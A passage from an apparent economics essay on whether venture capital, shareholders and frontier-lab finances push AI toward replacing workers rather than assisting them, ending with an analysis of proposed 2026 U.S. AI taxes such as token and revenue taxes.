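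Other researchers who separate automation from augmentation get nearly identical results for both. Bena and colleagues found that the number of new firms increased by similar amounts in industries where people use Claude to automate many tasks and in those where they use it to augment many tasks. The rise in unemployment risk before ChatGPT was also similar on either measure. People apparently delegate to AI and collaborate with it on many of the same tasks. If so, the tasks a start-up targets are weak evidence of whether it will replace the people who do them.

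Patents allow a comparison over a longer period. In *New Frontiers* (2022), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automating if it resembled descriptions of the tasks workers perform, and as augmenting if it resembled descriptions of what an occupation produces. Occupations exposed to many patents of one kind also tended to be exposed to many of the other, much as with Claude. But augmenting patents increased demand for an occupation's workers and led to new kinds of work, while automating patents reduced demand, an effect that has grown stronger since 1980.

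The patent study shows that researchers can separate automation from augmentation even when both affect the same jobs, if they compare technology with more than a list of tasks. Nobody seems to have applied this method to start-ups' products. Patents are a poor guide to recent AI companies because, as Fenoaltea and colleagues point out, much software is never patented and patent records appear with a delay.

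### What would settle the question

Y Combinator is a small part of the market. Its standard investment in all 1,723 AI companies in Shao and colleagues' sample would total about $860 million, less than half a percent of what four companies raised in the first quarter of 2026. Many of its companies later raise far more from other investors, but a study that counts companies weights failed and successful start-ups equally. Fenoaltea and colleagues note that generative AI is much more common than computer vision among Y Combinator's companies, and that they cannot tell whether this reflects general interest or Y Combinator's preferences.

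Even a complete list of funded companies would not show why investors chose them. If investors funded 100 start-ups, of which 60 automated work and 40 assisted workers, at least three explanations would fit.

| Explanation | Proposals to automate, and share funded | Proposals to assist, and share funded | Return on the weakest automation company funded, compared with the weakest assistive one |
|---|---|---|---|
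| Automation is easier to build | 600, 10% | 400, 10% | Equal |
| Customers pay more for automation | 500, 12% | 500, 8% | Equal |
| Investors favor automation for their own reasons | 500, 12% | 500, 8% | Lower |

Researchers would need to see rejected proposals to tell a shortage of assistive ideas from a preference for automation. They would also need data on returns to tell whether that preference comes from customers or investors. Investors who care only about returns should keep funding both kinds of company until the weakest funded company of each kind offers the same expected return. If they favor automation for other reasons, the weakest automation companies they fund will have lower expected returns than the weakest assistive ones.

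Data on rejected proposals alone are not enough. Founders who have read venture firms' essays may propose automation because they expect investors to want it, and investors' influence could then be mistaken for a difference in what founders can build. A convincing study therefore needs a change in investors' incentives that is unrelated to technology or customers. A change in fund size might work. If the arithmetic of venture funds pushes partners toward automation, a firm that raises a much larger fund should then back more products that replace workers than similar firms investing in the same sector and year.

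An experiment like the one on AngelList could test the first decision directly. Researchers could send investors truthful emails about a product that can either assist accountants or replace them, and randomly vary which use the email describes. They would also have to vary the stated market size, keeping it the same for both uses in some emails and making it larger for replacement in others, to separate a preference for automation from a preference for large markets.

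Finally, researchers would have to classify what each company sells, by whether customers pay per employee using the product or per finished piece of work, and then follow the customers' staff for several years. No published study appears to combine these elements. The studies of Y Combinator lack data on rejected applicants and on customers' employees, and Gupta and colleagues have deal sizes but no measure of what the products do. Y Combinator's records on the applicants it rejects, about 99 percent of the total, would be a good place to start.

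## Shareholders, corporate customers and the frontier labs

Most of the money behind AI comes from outside venture funds. Large companies buy AI out of their own budgets, and their shareholders judge the results. The frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models, raise money from stock markets, lenders and their own suppliers. None of these investors has to repay a fund's backers within ten years, so if they favor automation, their reasons must differ from those of venture capitalists.

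### What share prices reward

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) tested whether the stock market rewards companies whose work AI can do. They estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could handle, based on the tasks its employees perform. Programmers' tasks are highly exposed by this measure and most health care tasks are not. They then tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth, according to *AI and Finance* (2024), a summary on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum.

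In the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the portfolio earned 0.44 percent a day, or about 5 percent in total. This is the difference in returns between the two groups, not the rise in exposed companies' shares. For a company worth $10 billion, that difference is $500 million. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, they were expecting about $25 million more profit a year, which is 2.5 percent of a $1 billion payroll.

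Higher profit could come from employing fewer people or from getting more out of the same people. In a later version of the study, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues distinguished companies where AI could do the core tasks of a job from those where it could do only supplementary ones. They concluded that hiring and profitability after ChatGPT's release support the substitution of AI for labor. The effect on share prices was also stronger at companies that owned more data, which makes it less likely that something unrelated to AI caused it. But that effect was measured over only two weeks, when investors were guessing about a technology that hardly any company had used.

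The effect was distinct from that of having products exposed to AI. Investors therefore seem to value labor savings separately from new products, though not necessarily more.

Layoffs offer a more direct test, but few have been attributed to AI so far, so the evidence is mostly single cases rather than reliable averages. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it would cut about 4,000 jobs, close to half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the decision to AI. Block's shares rose sharply, but the company published its quarterly results and raised its profit forecast at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the layoffs. Studies of layoffs before generative AI generally found that share prices fell slightly on the announcement, because investors often took layoffs as a sign of weak sales. Attributing layoffs to AI could change that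 interpretation, which gives executives a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

There is no good evidence that shareholders reward cost cuts more than new products. The frontier labs are a counterexample, since investors value them for how fast they can sell new products. But a lab's customers may use those products to cut costs, so rewarding new products and rewarding cost cuts can support each other.

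### Managers who don't share profits

Shareholders also influence companies through the managers they appoint. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) compares American and Danish companies that appointed a chief executive with a business degree to companies whose chief executive had none. Within five years of the appointment, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark, relative to the other companies. Labor's share of income fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark.

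These companies had not followed a different trend before the appointment. Acemoglu, He and le Maire also used management changes caused by a retirement or death, which a company is less likely to have timed to suit its plans for wages. For Denmark, they used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to separate the effect of a business education from the characteristics of the people who choose one. They conclude in the 2022 working paper that practices and values acquired in business education cause the effect.

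The difference comes from how managers share higher profits. When profit per worker rises by 10 percent, wages rise by about 1 percent under managers without a business degree and not at all under managers with one, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who summarized the paper on his blog. For an employee earning $50,000, a 1 percent raise is $500.

This is good evidence that some managers try to reduce worker rents, but weak evidence that they automate more. Companies with business-trained managers did not invest more than others or increase output or employment faster. These managers also did no better at raising sales or profits when export opportunities appeared. They seem to have moved income from workers to owners without changing production. Lower wages also make automation less attractive. If a worker's pay falls from $100,000 to $94,000, an AI service that costs $96,000 is no longer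 worth buying.

The first version of the paper came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT. AI can now do office work that older machines could not, which gives managers who want to keep more of the profit another way to do so. Researchers could test whether business-trained managers do this by comparing how much they and other managers spend on AI and how many people they employ afterward.

### What a frontier lab has to earn

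Anthropic gave the most detailed public account of a frontier lab's finances on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, the first in the filing.

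Anthropic's computing commitments are much larger than its current revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts them at $637 billion to almost $650 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. The totals may differ because they treat cancellable contracts differently. One such contract, with SpaceX, could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Many of the computing contracts last for years and set minimum payments, while many of Anthropic's customers pay only for what they use and can leave.

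If Anthropic spread $637 billion in computing payments evenly over ten years and held computing at 48 percent of revenue, it would need about $133 billion in revenue a year. That is twice its pace in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Investors hope for far more. Before the filing, *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reported an ambition of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs, which has a reason to be optimistic as a lead bank on the share sale, forecast about $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*).

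The table compares these figures with two markets. An analyst quoted by Fried says companies outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on business software. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter on the filing that Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025.

| Yearly revenue | Basis | Share of business software spending | Share of the value of knowledge work |
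|---|---|---|---|
| $67 billion | Third-quarter 2026 pace | 4% | 0.2% |
| $133 billion | Covers computing commitments at 48% of revenue | 9% | 0.3% |
| $200 billion | Reported ambition | 13% | 0.5% |
| $685 billion | Goldman Sachs forecast for 2030 | 46% | 1.7% |

Anthropic could therefore meet its commitments from a modest share of software budgets, without taking any money from payrolls. Meeting the Goldman Sachs forecast the same way would take nearly half of all business software spending. Anthropic could hardly win that much while OpenAI, Google and others compete for the same customers, so most of the forecast revenue would have to come from budgets that now pay for something else, or from work that nobody does yet.

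Even then, the money need not come from replacing people. Employers could reach the 1.7 percent by spending $1,700 a year on AI for every $100,000 of pay, which is reasonable for a tool that makes staff even 5 percent more productive. Or AI could replace 3.4 percent of knowledge workers for half their pay. Which route a lab takes depends on which is easier to sell. The productivity tool requires nearly every employer in the world to buy it, while replacement requires only a small number to reorganize.

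### Payment per person and payment per use

Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and from metered usage, which is billed by the amount of text a model processes. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that businesses supplied roughly 80 percent of revenue before the filing, and Morningstar expects usage charges to replace subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers pay at least $100,000 a year, and the largest five account for about a quarter of revenue. Business users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%*.

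Charging per person and charging for usage create different incentives. A customer that buys $75 monthly subscriptions for 100 office workers pays $90,000 a year. If it cuts half of those workers, it pays only $45,000, so a seller who charges per person has some reason to want customers to keep their staff. A seller who charges for usage loses nothing when staff leave, and may gain if software agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) take over their work.

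But metering also rewards augmentation, because a programmer who keeps her job and directs ten agents all day uses far more computing than one who asks an occasional question. Metering removes a reason to protect jobs, but does not by itself create a reason to eliminate them.

Falling prices push the labs to find more work for their models. Anthropic states in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with the previous version. Customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. The minimum payments add to this pressure, because computing that a lab has paid for and cannot sell is wasted. A lab with spare capacity gains as much from selling an hour of computing for an agent that replaces a bookkeeper as for an agent that helps one.

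The cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing and resell its models also gain when customers use more AI, whatever they use it for. About 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What the labs write about replacing work

In the filing, Anthropic describes products that augment workers, but its $40 trillion market figure is the value of work that people do now. It writes that its agent Claude Cowork works with professionals on "end-to-end business tasks", and it calls such agents Virtual Collaborators that "work alongside humans". Anthropic says its opportunity is to expand that $40 trillion, which could mean more work for people, more work by machines, or both.

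In August 2026 Nolan described a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, based on all the work AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market for products that do work from end to end is "essentially the labor market for that work output." He expected professional investors to treat the figure as a mission statement and base their revenue forecasts on contracts and planned products. The Chinese business outlet Yicai similarly argued in *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026) that payrolls may be AI's largest potential market but are not the labs' revenue, because customers, cloud providers and specialist software companies will take much of the savings.

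Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. A company holding the founders' special share has 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

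Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot order Anthropic to automate more or less. They can sell their shares, which lowers the price at which Anthropic raises money for computing, and it may need to raise more because its commitments are so large. The charter doesn't settle how much to automate either, since the directors could reasonably believe that automating most work and sharing the proceeds would benefit humanity in the long run. In *Fortune*, Chakravorti (2026) criticized the filing for spending 69,800 words on risks to investors and saying little about risks to everyone else.

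OpenAI's 2018 charter is more explicit. It defines artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI wants to benefit everyone, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The goal is therefore automation, and OpenAI adopted it before it had a commercial product. This supports the view that the labs' direction comes from engineers' own ambitions as well as investors' money.

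### Are general models beyond investors' reach?

The strongest objection to the claim that investor incentives steer AI development is that frontier models are general. A model trained to write, reason and use a computer can draft a contract for a lawyer or for a client who no longer employs one. Investor incentives would then affect products and marketing but leave the underlying capabilities much the same.

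Usage data gives the objection some support. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that 52 percent of tasks in the 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index were classed as augmentation, up from 47 percent in 2025. This figure covers conversations between people and Claude. In the September 2025 edition, 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns. The same models served both groups, so the difference came from the customers and the products around the model. People may also review much of the output of the automated calls.

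Developers no longer rely on general training alone. They also choose particular skills to train and buy the material to do it, so investors' preference for one use over another can affect what models learn to do. That preference would hardly matter if models improved mainly through more computing and more text, because the amount of money would then determine how capable they became.

### Training on office work

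After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it in simulated workplaces called training environments, each with a task, the necessary software and an automatic grader. The model might receive an accounting program and a folder of invoices, with instructions to close the books for March. It tries many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Developers need thousands of these tasks, each imitating part of a job.

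These environments cost money, so labs have to choose which jobs to copy. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Labs also buy data from experts. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models. By hiring bankers, a lab chooses to improve its models at junior bankers' work before other work, such as aircraft maintenance.

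Besides choosing the job, a lab decides what the grader rewards. If the score depends on a finished set of accounts, the model learns to work without help, because asking a bookkeeper a question is wasted effort. If the environment includes a simulated bookkeeper, and the score depends on whether she finds the error and can explain it afterward, the model earns points for asking good questions. Both environments would teach accounting, but the first would produce a better substitute for a bookkeeper and the second a better assistant to one. A general model can therefore still be better suited to one use than the other.

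Customers' spending seems to influence which jobs the labs focus on first. Programmers use far more metered computing than other office workers, and the labs have invested heavily in coding. But coding is also one of the easiest skills to train and grade, because a computer can check whether a program runs. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which would make coding a priority even if no customer paid for it. Any of these reasons would have led a lab to invest in coding.

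Economists could use training environments to test the objection about general models. Suppose a lab buys environments for banking and none for insurance. If its next model improves equally at both, the skills are general and spending has little effect on which skills improve. If it improves by 20 points at banking and 5 at insurance, spending has a large effect. The labs have the data to run this comparison, but they treat what they buy as a trade secret.

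### Tests that leave people out

Labs also set goals when they choose benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most benchmarks score a model working alone, usually against a person working alone, and that this steers developers toward replacing people. In OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, for example, experts compare a model's finished work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which.

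A benchmark that tests models working alone can favor the wrong one for an employer that keeps its staff. Suppose model A completes 80 percent of tasks alone and 84 percent with a person, while model B completes 75 percent alone and 90 percent with a person. Model A leads the benchmark, but the employer would do better with model B. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others (2021) in which making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found it hard to predict the system's errors. Benchmarks also tend to reward confident answers, and few measure whether a model asks useful questions or helps its user learn.

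Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people and AI together. They would measure the quality and speed of the team's work, how much the person learns, how much mental effort the work takes, and whether the person relies on the model only when they should. To limit the cost, they suggest three levels of testing: cheap tests of the AI alone for basic ability, simulated users for quick comparisons, and real people for systems close to release. They would keep testing AI alone because they consider it essential for some systems, such as self-driving cars.

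Testing models with people is slow and expensive, and simulated users are probably less tired, biased and varied than real people. Teams of people and AI also don't always do better. In one study that Kulveit and colleagues cite, such teams judged medical evidence more accurately than either people or AI did alone, but another found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and trust. As models improve, people may add so little that testing models in teams ranks them in the same order as testing them alone.

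Kulveit and colleagues also do not measure how much benchmarks steer development. They cite earlier work for the general point that benchmarks guide progress, but do not compare labs that use different tests. Solo benchmarks are also cheaper, and researchers adopted them long before AI attracted large investments, so their popularity is poor evidence that investors want automation. Investors may still reinforce their use, because a lab can show shareholders a solo score that beats professionals, and such a score fits a market measured by the value of people's work.

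## Using taxes to change the direction

A tax can redirect AI development only if it changes which products are worth building. Taxes on wages probably do this, because inventors respond to how much their customers would save on labor. Most of the AI taxes American politicians proposed in 2026 are too small or too broad to have the same effect, so they would mainly raise money. Some could hurt tools that help workers more than products that replace workers.

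### The case against taxing machines

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with good enough taxes elsewhere should not tax the machines and materials that businesses use in production, even if it wants to reduce inequality. Suppose a machine can pack an order for $9 and a worker can do it for $10. A 20 percent tax raises the machine's cost to $10.80, so the company uses the worker. The tax then raises nothing, and society spends $10 on a job it could have done for $9. If the government taxes incomes or finished goods instead, the company still picks the cheaper method, which leaves more to share out.

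This result holds only if the government can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate, for example by taxing packers' wages less than engineers' wages. Real governments cannot do this, and economists have found cases where, under that limit, a tax on machines does some good.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study a government that can see how much people earn but not whether their work is routine. If it taxes high incomes heavily to support routine workers, high earners work less. A tax on robots raises routine workers' pay directly, so the government can rely less on income tax. They find that the robot tax is worthwhile only until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, retire.

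*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) derives a formula for the best tax on robots from estimates of how one more robot changes wages at each level of income. For the United States, the formula gives a tax rate in the low single digits. The best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality is growing.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) gives a reason for the government to slow automation that does not depend on reducing inequality. In the paper's model, displaced workers take a long time to move into new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Automation uses resources now and brings returns later, but these workers need money now. Companies ignore that need when they decide how fast to automate, so the government can improve efficiency by slowing automation. The argument is weaker if the government gives displaced workers enough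 income during the transition.

These papers are about how many machines companies should use, so they are of little help in judging whether a tax would change what inventors design. The first two also justify the tax on the grounds that robots harm lower-paid workers. But AI can do the work of well-paid programmers and analysts, so a tax that protected their wages could increase inequality.

### What better tax rates could achieve

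In their 2020 study of the tax code, Acemoglu and colleagues simulated how different taxes would affect the American economy. The best tax on capital in their model follows approximately

t/(1 − t) = m/ε

where t is the tax rate, ε is the percentage by which the supply of capital rises when savers keep 1 percent more of their return, and m is larger when the government needs more revenue. The same rule applies to labor, with a reduction because other problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Since Acemoglu and colleagues use similar values of ε for both, their best tax on labor is lower than their best tax on capital. They put the rates at 18.22 and 26.65 percent, compared with actual rates of about 25.5 and 10 percent in the 2010s.

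| Reform | Employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Best rates on labor and capital | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

The more modest reforms raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. The best tax rates would also reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. But the welfare gain is worth only 0.38 percent of consumption, partly because people who take jobs give up time they valued.

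An automation tax helps only if the government cannot reach the best tax rates. At those rates, prices reflect what labor and machines are worth to society, so companies automate the right tasks, as Diamond and Mirrlees would predict. If labor taxes stay too high, an automation tax can help by discouraging automation that saves very little. Under the 10.15 percent tax, companies automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. A company would keep a $40 worker rather than buy a $38 machine, which saves 5 percent, but it would still buy a $28 machine, which saves 30 percent.

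The automation tax raises labor's share of income more than the best rates do, probably because those rates also make machines more expensive in tasks that machines will keep doing. Companies that need those tasks done then spend more on them. An automation tax applies only where people could plausibly do the work, so Acemoglu and colleagues sometimes recommend combining it with a lower tax on capital in general.

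The results depend heavily on how strongly savers respond to taxes, which ε measures. Acemoglu and colleagues set ε at 0.65 for capital, but some of their critics prefer 6 or more. With m unchanged and ε at 6, the best tax on capital would fall from about 27 percent to about 4 percent, which is close to the current rate on software. The government would then have to raise most of its revenue from labor and would have little reason to tax machines more.

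Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a case in which automation projects compete with other inventions that are better for workers. In this version of the model, the government should redirect innovation away from automation even if it has set the best tax rates. This part of the theory is the most relevant to investors, but it calls for a policy aimed at inventors, and taxes on the use of machines affect them only indirectly.

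### Equal rates and lower payroll taxes

Many proposals aim for parity, meaning equal tax rates on labor and capital. Equal rates would still favor machines, because the tax on software applies only to its net return. The $100 of software in the earlier tax example has to earn about $30 a year, of which only $5 is return. Taxing that $5 at 25.5 percent, the rate on labor, would raise the required earnings to about $31.70. A machine could then use up to 27 percent more resources than a worker and still be cheaper, down from 33 percent today.

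Cutting the tax rate on wages from 25.5 to 15.5 percent would change the comparison much more, reducing the machine's advantage to about 17 percent. Inventors would probably respond too, since the machinery makers that Hémous and colleagues studied filed fewer automation patents when low-skill labor became cheaper. In Norway, companies focused their research on saving labor after a payroll tax increase.

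A payroll tax cut may not bring back jobs that companies have already eliminated. Norwegian employment did not recover when the tax came back down. If workers already bear the tax through lower pay, a cut will raise their pay and leave the cost of employing them unchanged.

Abolishing the employer's half of the payroll tax would cost roughly $900 billion a year, more than twice what the corporate tax raises. The government would have to replace the money, much of which pays for Social Security and Medicare. A broad consumption tax could raise that much, but it would recreate part of the problem by reducing what workers can buy with their wages. Its rate could be lower than the payroll tax rate because owners of capital would also pay it when they spend.

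### Taxing automation itself

The automation tax in the simulation applies to machines only in tasks where people have an advantage over them. No tax office knows which tasks those are. South Korea avoided this problem when it reduced its tax credit for automation equipment, because the credit already applied to a defined category. Software is harder to classify. An accounting program may prepare entries for a bookkeeper to check in one company and replace the bookkeeper in another, and the developer may not know which it will do.

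*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, lists four taxes that employers would pay because they automate: a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. The last two tax what happens to workers, so they avoid the need to define automation.

A layoff tax would miss much of the automation that economists have observed. It would not apply to companies that cut jobs by hiring fewer people, as the Norwegian companies mostly did, or to start-ups that never employed anyone. An established firm that laid off 100 accountants and replaced them with AI would owe the tax, but a new company that used AI to take over the firm's clients would not. The tax could therefore move automation from established firms to start-ups without reducing it.

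If the tax applied only to layoffs caused by AI, employers would stop attributing layoffs to AI. Representative Sara Jacobs of California has co-sponsored a separate bill that would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Employers would report these layoffs more honestly if no tax depended on the reports.

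### Taxing tokens

Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Developers already count them to bill their largest customers, so a token tax is much easier to collect than an automation tax. But the number of tokens a product uses is a poor indicator of whether it replaces workers.

Suppose an AI agent that uses $3,000 of tokens a year replaces a clerk who costs her employer $60,000 a year, saving the employer $57,000. Another employer pays $1,000 a year for the tokens used by a copilot that raises an employee's output by $1,800, for a net gain of $800. A 20 percent token tax that customers pay in full adds $600 to the agent's cost, about 1 percent of the saving, and $200 to the copilot's, a quarter of its net gain.

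Both employers would still buy, because the copilot would pay for itself unless the tax exceeded 80 percent, and the agent unless it exceeded 1,900 percent. But developers and their investors can earn only part of what customers gain. If the tax cuts the gain from copilots by a quarter and hardly changes the gain from agents, investors have more reason to fund agents.

The table compares how several taxes affect the two products. It assumes that the clerk's $60,000 includes the employer's payroll tax and that employers bear that tax.

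| Change in tax | Agent's saving of $57,000 falls by | Copilot's net gain of $800 falls by |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $90 (0.2%) | $30 (4%) |
| 20% token tax | $600 (1%) | $200 (25%) |
| No employer payroll tax | $4,260 (7%) | $0 to $130 (0 to 16%) |

Removing the employer's payroll tax reduces the saving from the agent seven times as much as the token tax does. The copilot keeps its full value if it lets the employee produce more, but it is worth less if it saves hours of her time, because each hour now costs the employer less.

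The comparison would be less favorable to the agent if it used more computing. An agent that needed $50,000 of tokens to replace the clerk would save $10,000, and a 20 percent tax on those tokens would cancel the savings. A token tax therefore discourages so-so automation that uses a lot of computing, but less so as computing gets cheaper.

The effect also depends on whether the tax applies to tokens or to the price of the finished product. If a start-up charged $30,000 for the clerk's work, a 20 percent tax on that price would be $6,000, while the tax on a $1,000 copilot would still be $200. Because investors hope to sell autopilots for a large share of the wages they replace, a tax on revenue would fall more heavily on autopilots than a tax on tokens would.

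A fixed tax per token could be much larger than any of these. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging a "fraction of a cent" on large-scale corporate AI use but did not specify the amount, according to Bloomberg Government. A charge of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to the cost of a million tokens, many times what developers usually charge for them. A fixed charge would also become a larger share of the cost as token prices fell.

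### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders proposed several taxes on the AI industry in 2026. The table shows the latest available status of each proposal.

| Proposal | Main tax | Does the tax depend on replacing workers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, Foushee, Jacobs) | Tax on large AI companies' tokens or revenue | Only for some users of open-weight models | Introduced August 6, referred to two House committees |
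| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | No | Introduced September 24, no co-sponsors the next day |
| Data center proposal (Wyden) | Fewer tax breaks for data centers and a new excise tax | No | Draft published August 6 |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (Warner) | No immediate expensing for certain AI data centers | No | Introduced in July |
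| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | One-time 50% tax, paid in shares | No | Introduced in June, no co-sponsors by late September |

Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is the most directly connected to automation. AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, as long as unemployment is 5 percent or less. Above that, the rates would rise with unemployment. The token tax is higher only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so it is probably meant for companies that give AI away with other products. The bill would spend the money through a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department.

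In Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the sponsors say the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. But at the starting rate, the tax on the clerk's replacement would be only $90, about 2 percent of the $4,260 in payroll tax that the employer no longer pays. The rate would have to be about 140 percent to match the $4,260.

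Raising the rates when unemployment rises would do little to change this. Each developer's product has a negligible effect on national unemployment, so a developer that chose to build copilots would not lower its own tax rate. The rates would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

The bill treats automation and augmentation differently only for companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. These companies would pay the tax themselves if they used the models to reduce workforce costs, but a company that gave its staff an open-weight copilot would owe nothing. An automation tax needs this kind of distinction, but it would be the hardest part of the bill to enforce, because officials would have to decide why a company's payroll had fallen.

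Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would put the revenue from his three taxes into an AI Horizon Fund, with a $30 billion advance from the Treasury, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would pay for work programs in jobs that rely on human judgment and physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's wage for 26 weeks. The higher benefits would address the problem Beraja and Zorzi identify, without slowing automation.

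Kelly's tax on AI usage could produce odd results. The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of data. That is about 1,700 words of plain text, while a one-megabyte image would count as 100 units. If officials measured output by file size, a designer who generated one such image would owe as much tax as a law firm that generated 170,000 words of contracts, even though file size doesn't measure the labor replaced or the computing used.

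*Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's collection of supporters' statements, quotes Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, as saying that the bill would push AI adoption in a pro-worker direction. The bill's spending might do that if it increased demand for people's work, but its taxes would not, because they would be the same for a copilot and an agent that produced the same amount of data.

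Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wants to remove data centers' investment incentives, including immediate expensing, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. If companies had to deduct servers over about five years, the servers would cost roughly 2 percent more at a 5 percent interest rate. If servers made up half the cost of tokens, the effect would be similar to a 1 percent token tax, or about $30 for the clerk's replacement. Data center owners would also have less cash while building, which might slow construction more than the higher cost would. Either way, the change would affect both agents and copilots.

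Sanders's bill would give the government a 50 percent stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would hold voting shares, which it could use to change what the companies build. But the fund holding the shares would also pay dividends to taxpayers, so its managers would have a reason to vote for whatever was most profitable.

A smaller proposal may do more for augmentation than any of these taxes. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on training employees to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. An employer would get $300 back for spending $1,000 to teach a clerk to write better prompts, but nothing for replacing her. However, the credit could also pay for training that companies would have provided anyway.

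Most of the 34 options on Ramzanali's list resemble the taxes in the congressional bills. Ten apply to data centers, two to chips, three to data and ten to AI companies and their products. Five are general reforms, such as higher taxes on capital gains, and only the four automation taxes depend on what employers do with their workers. Ramzanali gives several reasons for taxing AI, including making data centers bear the costs they impose on communities, but does not recommend any one option. Repealing the section 1202 exemption for investors in small companies, one of the general reforms, might even remove a slight advantage for augmentation, because the exemption excludes many companies that sell finished professional work.

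### Slowing AI or raising money

Casar argues in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job losses and fund a jobs program. Gordon and Patel reply in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center analysis, that these goals conflict. A tax that sharply reduced AI use would leave little to tax, and one that raised a lot of money would probably do little to slow AI down.

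The proposed rates fit their second case, though even the revenue would be modest. Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, so a 3 percent tax on all of it would raise $2 billion. That could pay 40,000 people $50,000 each, but it is about 0.1 percent of what payroll taxes raise.

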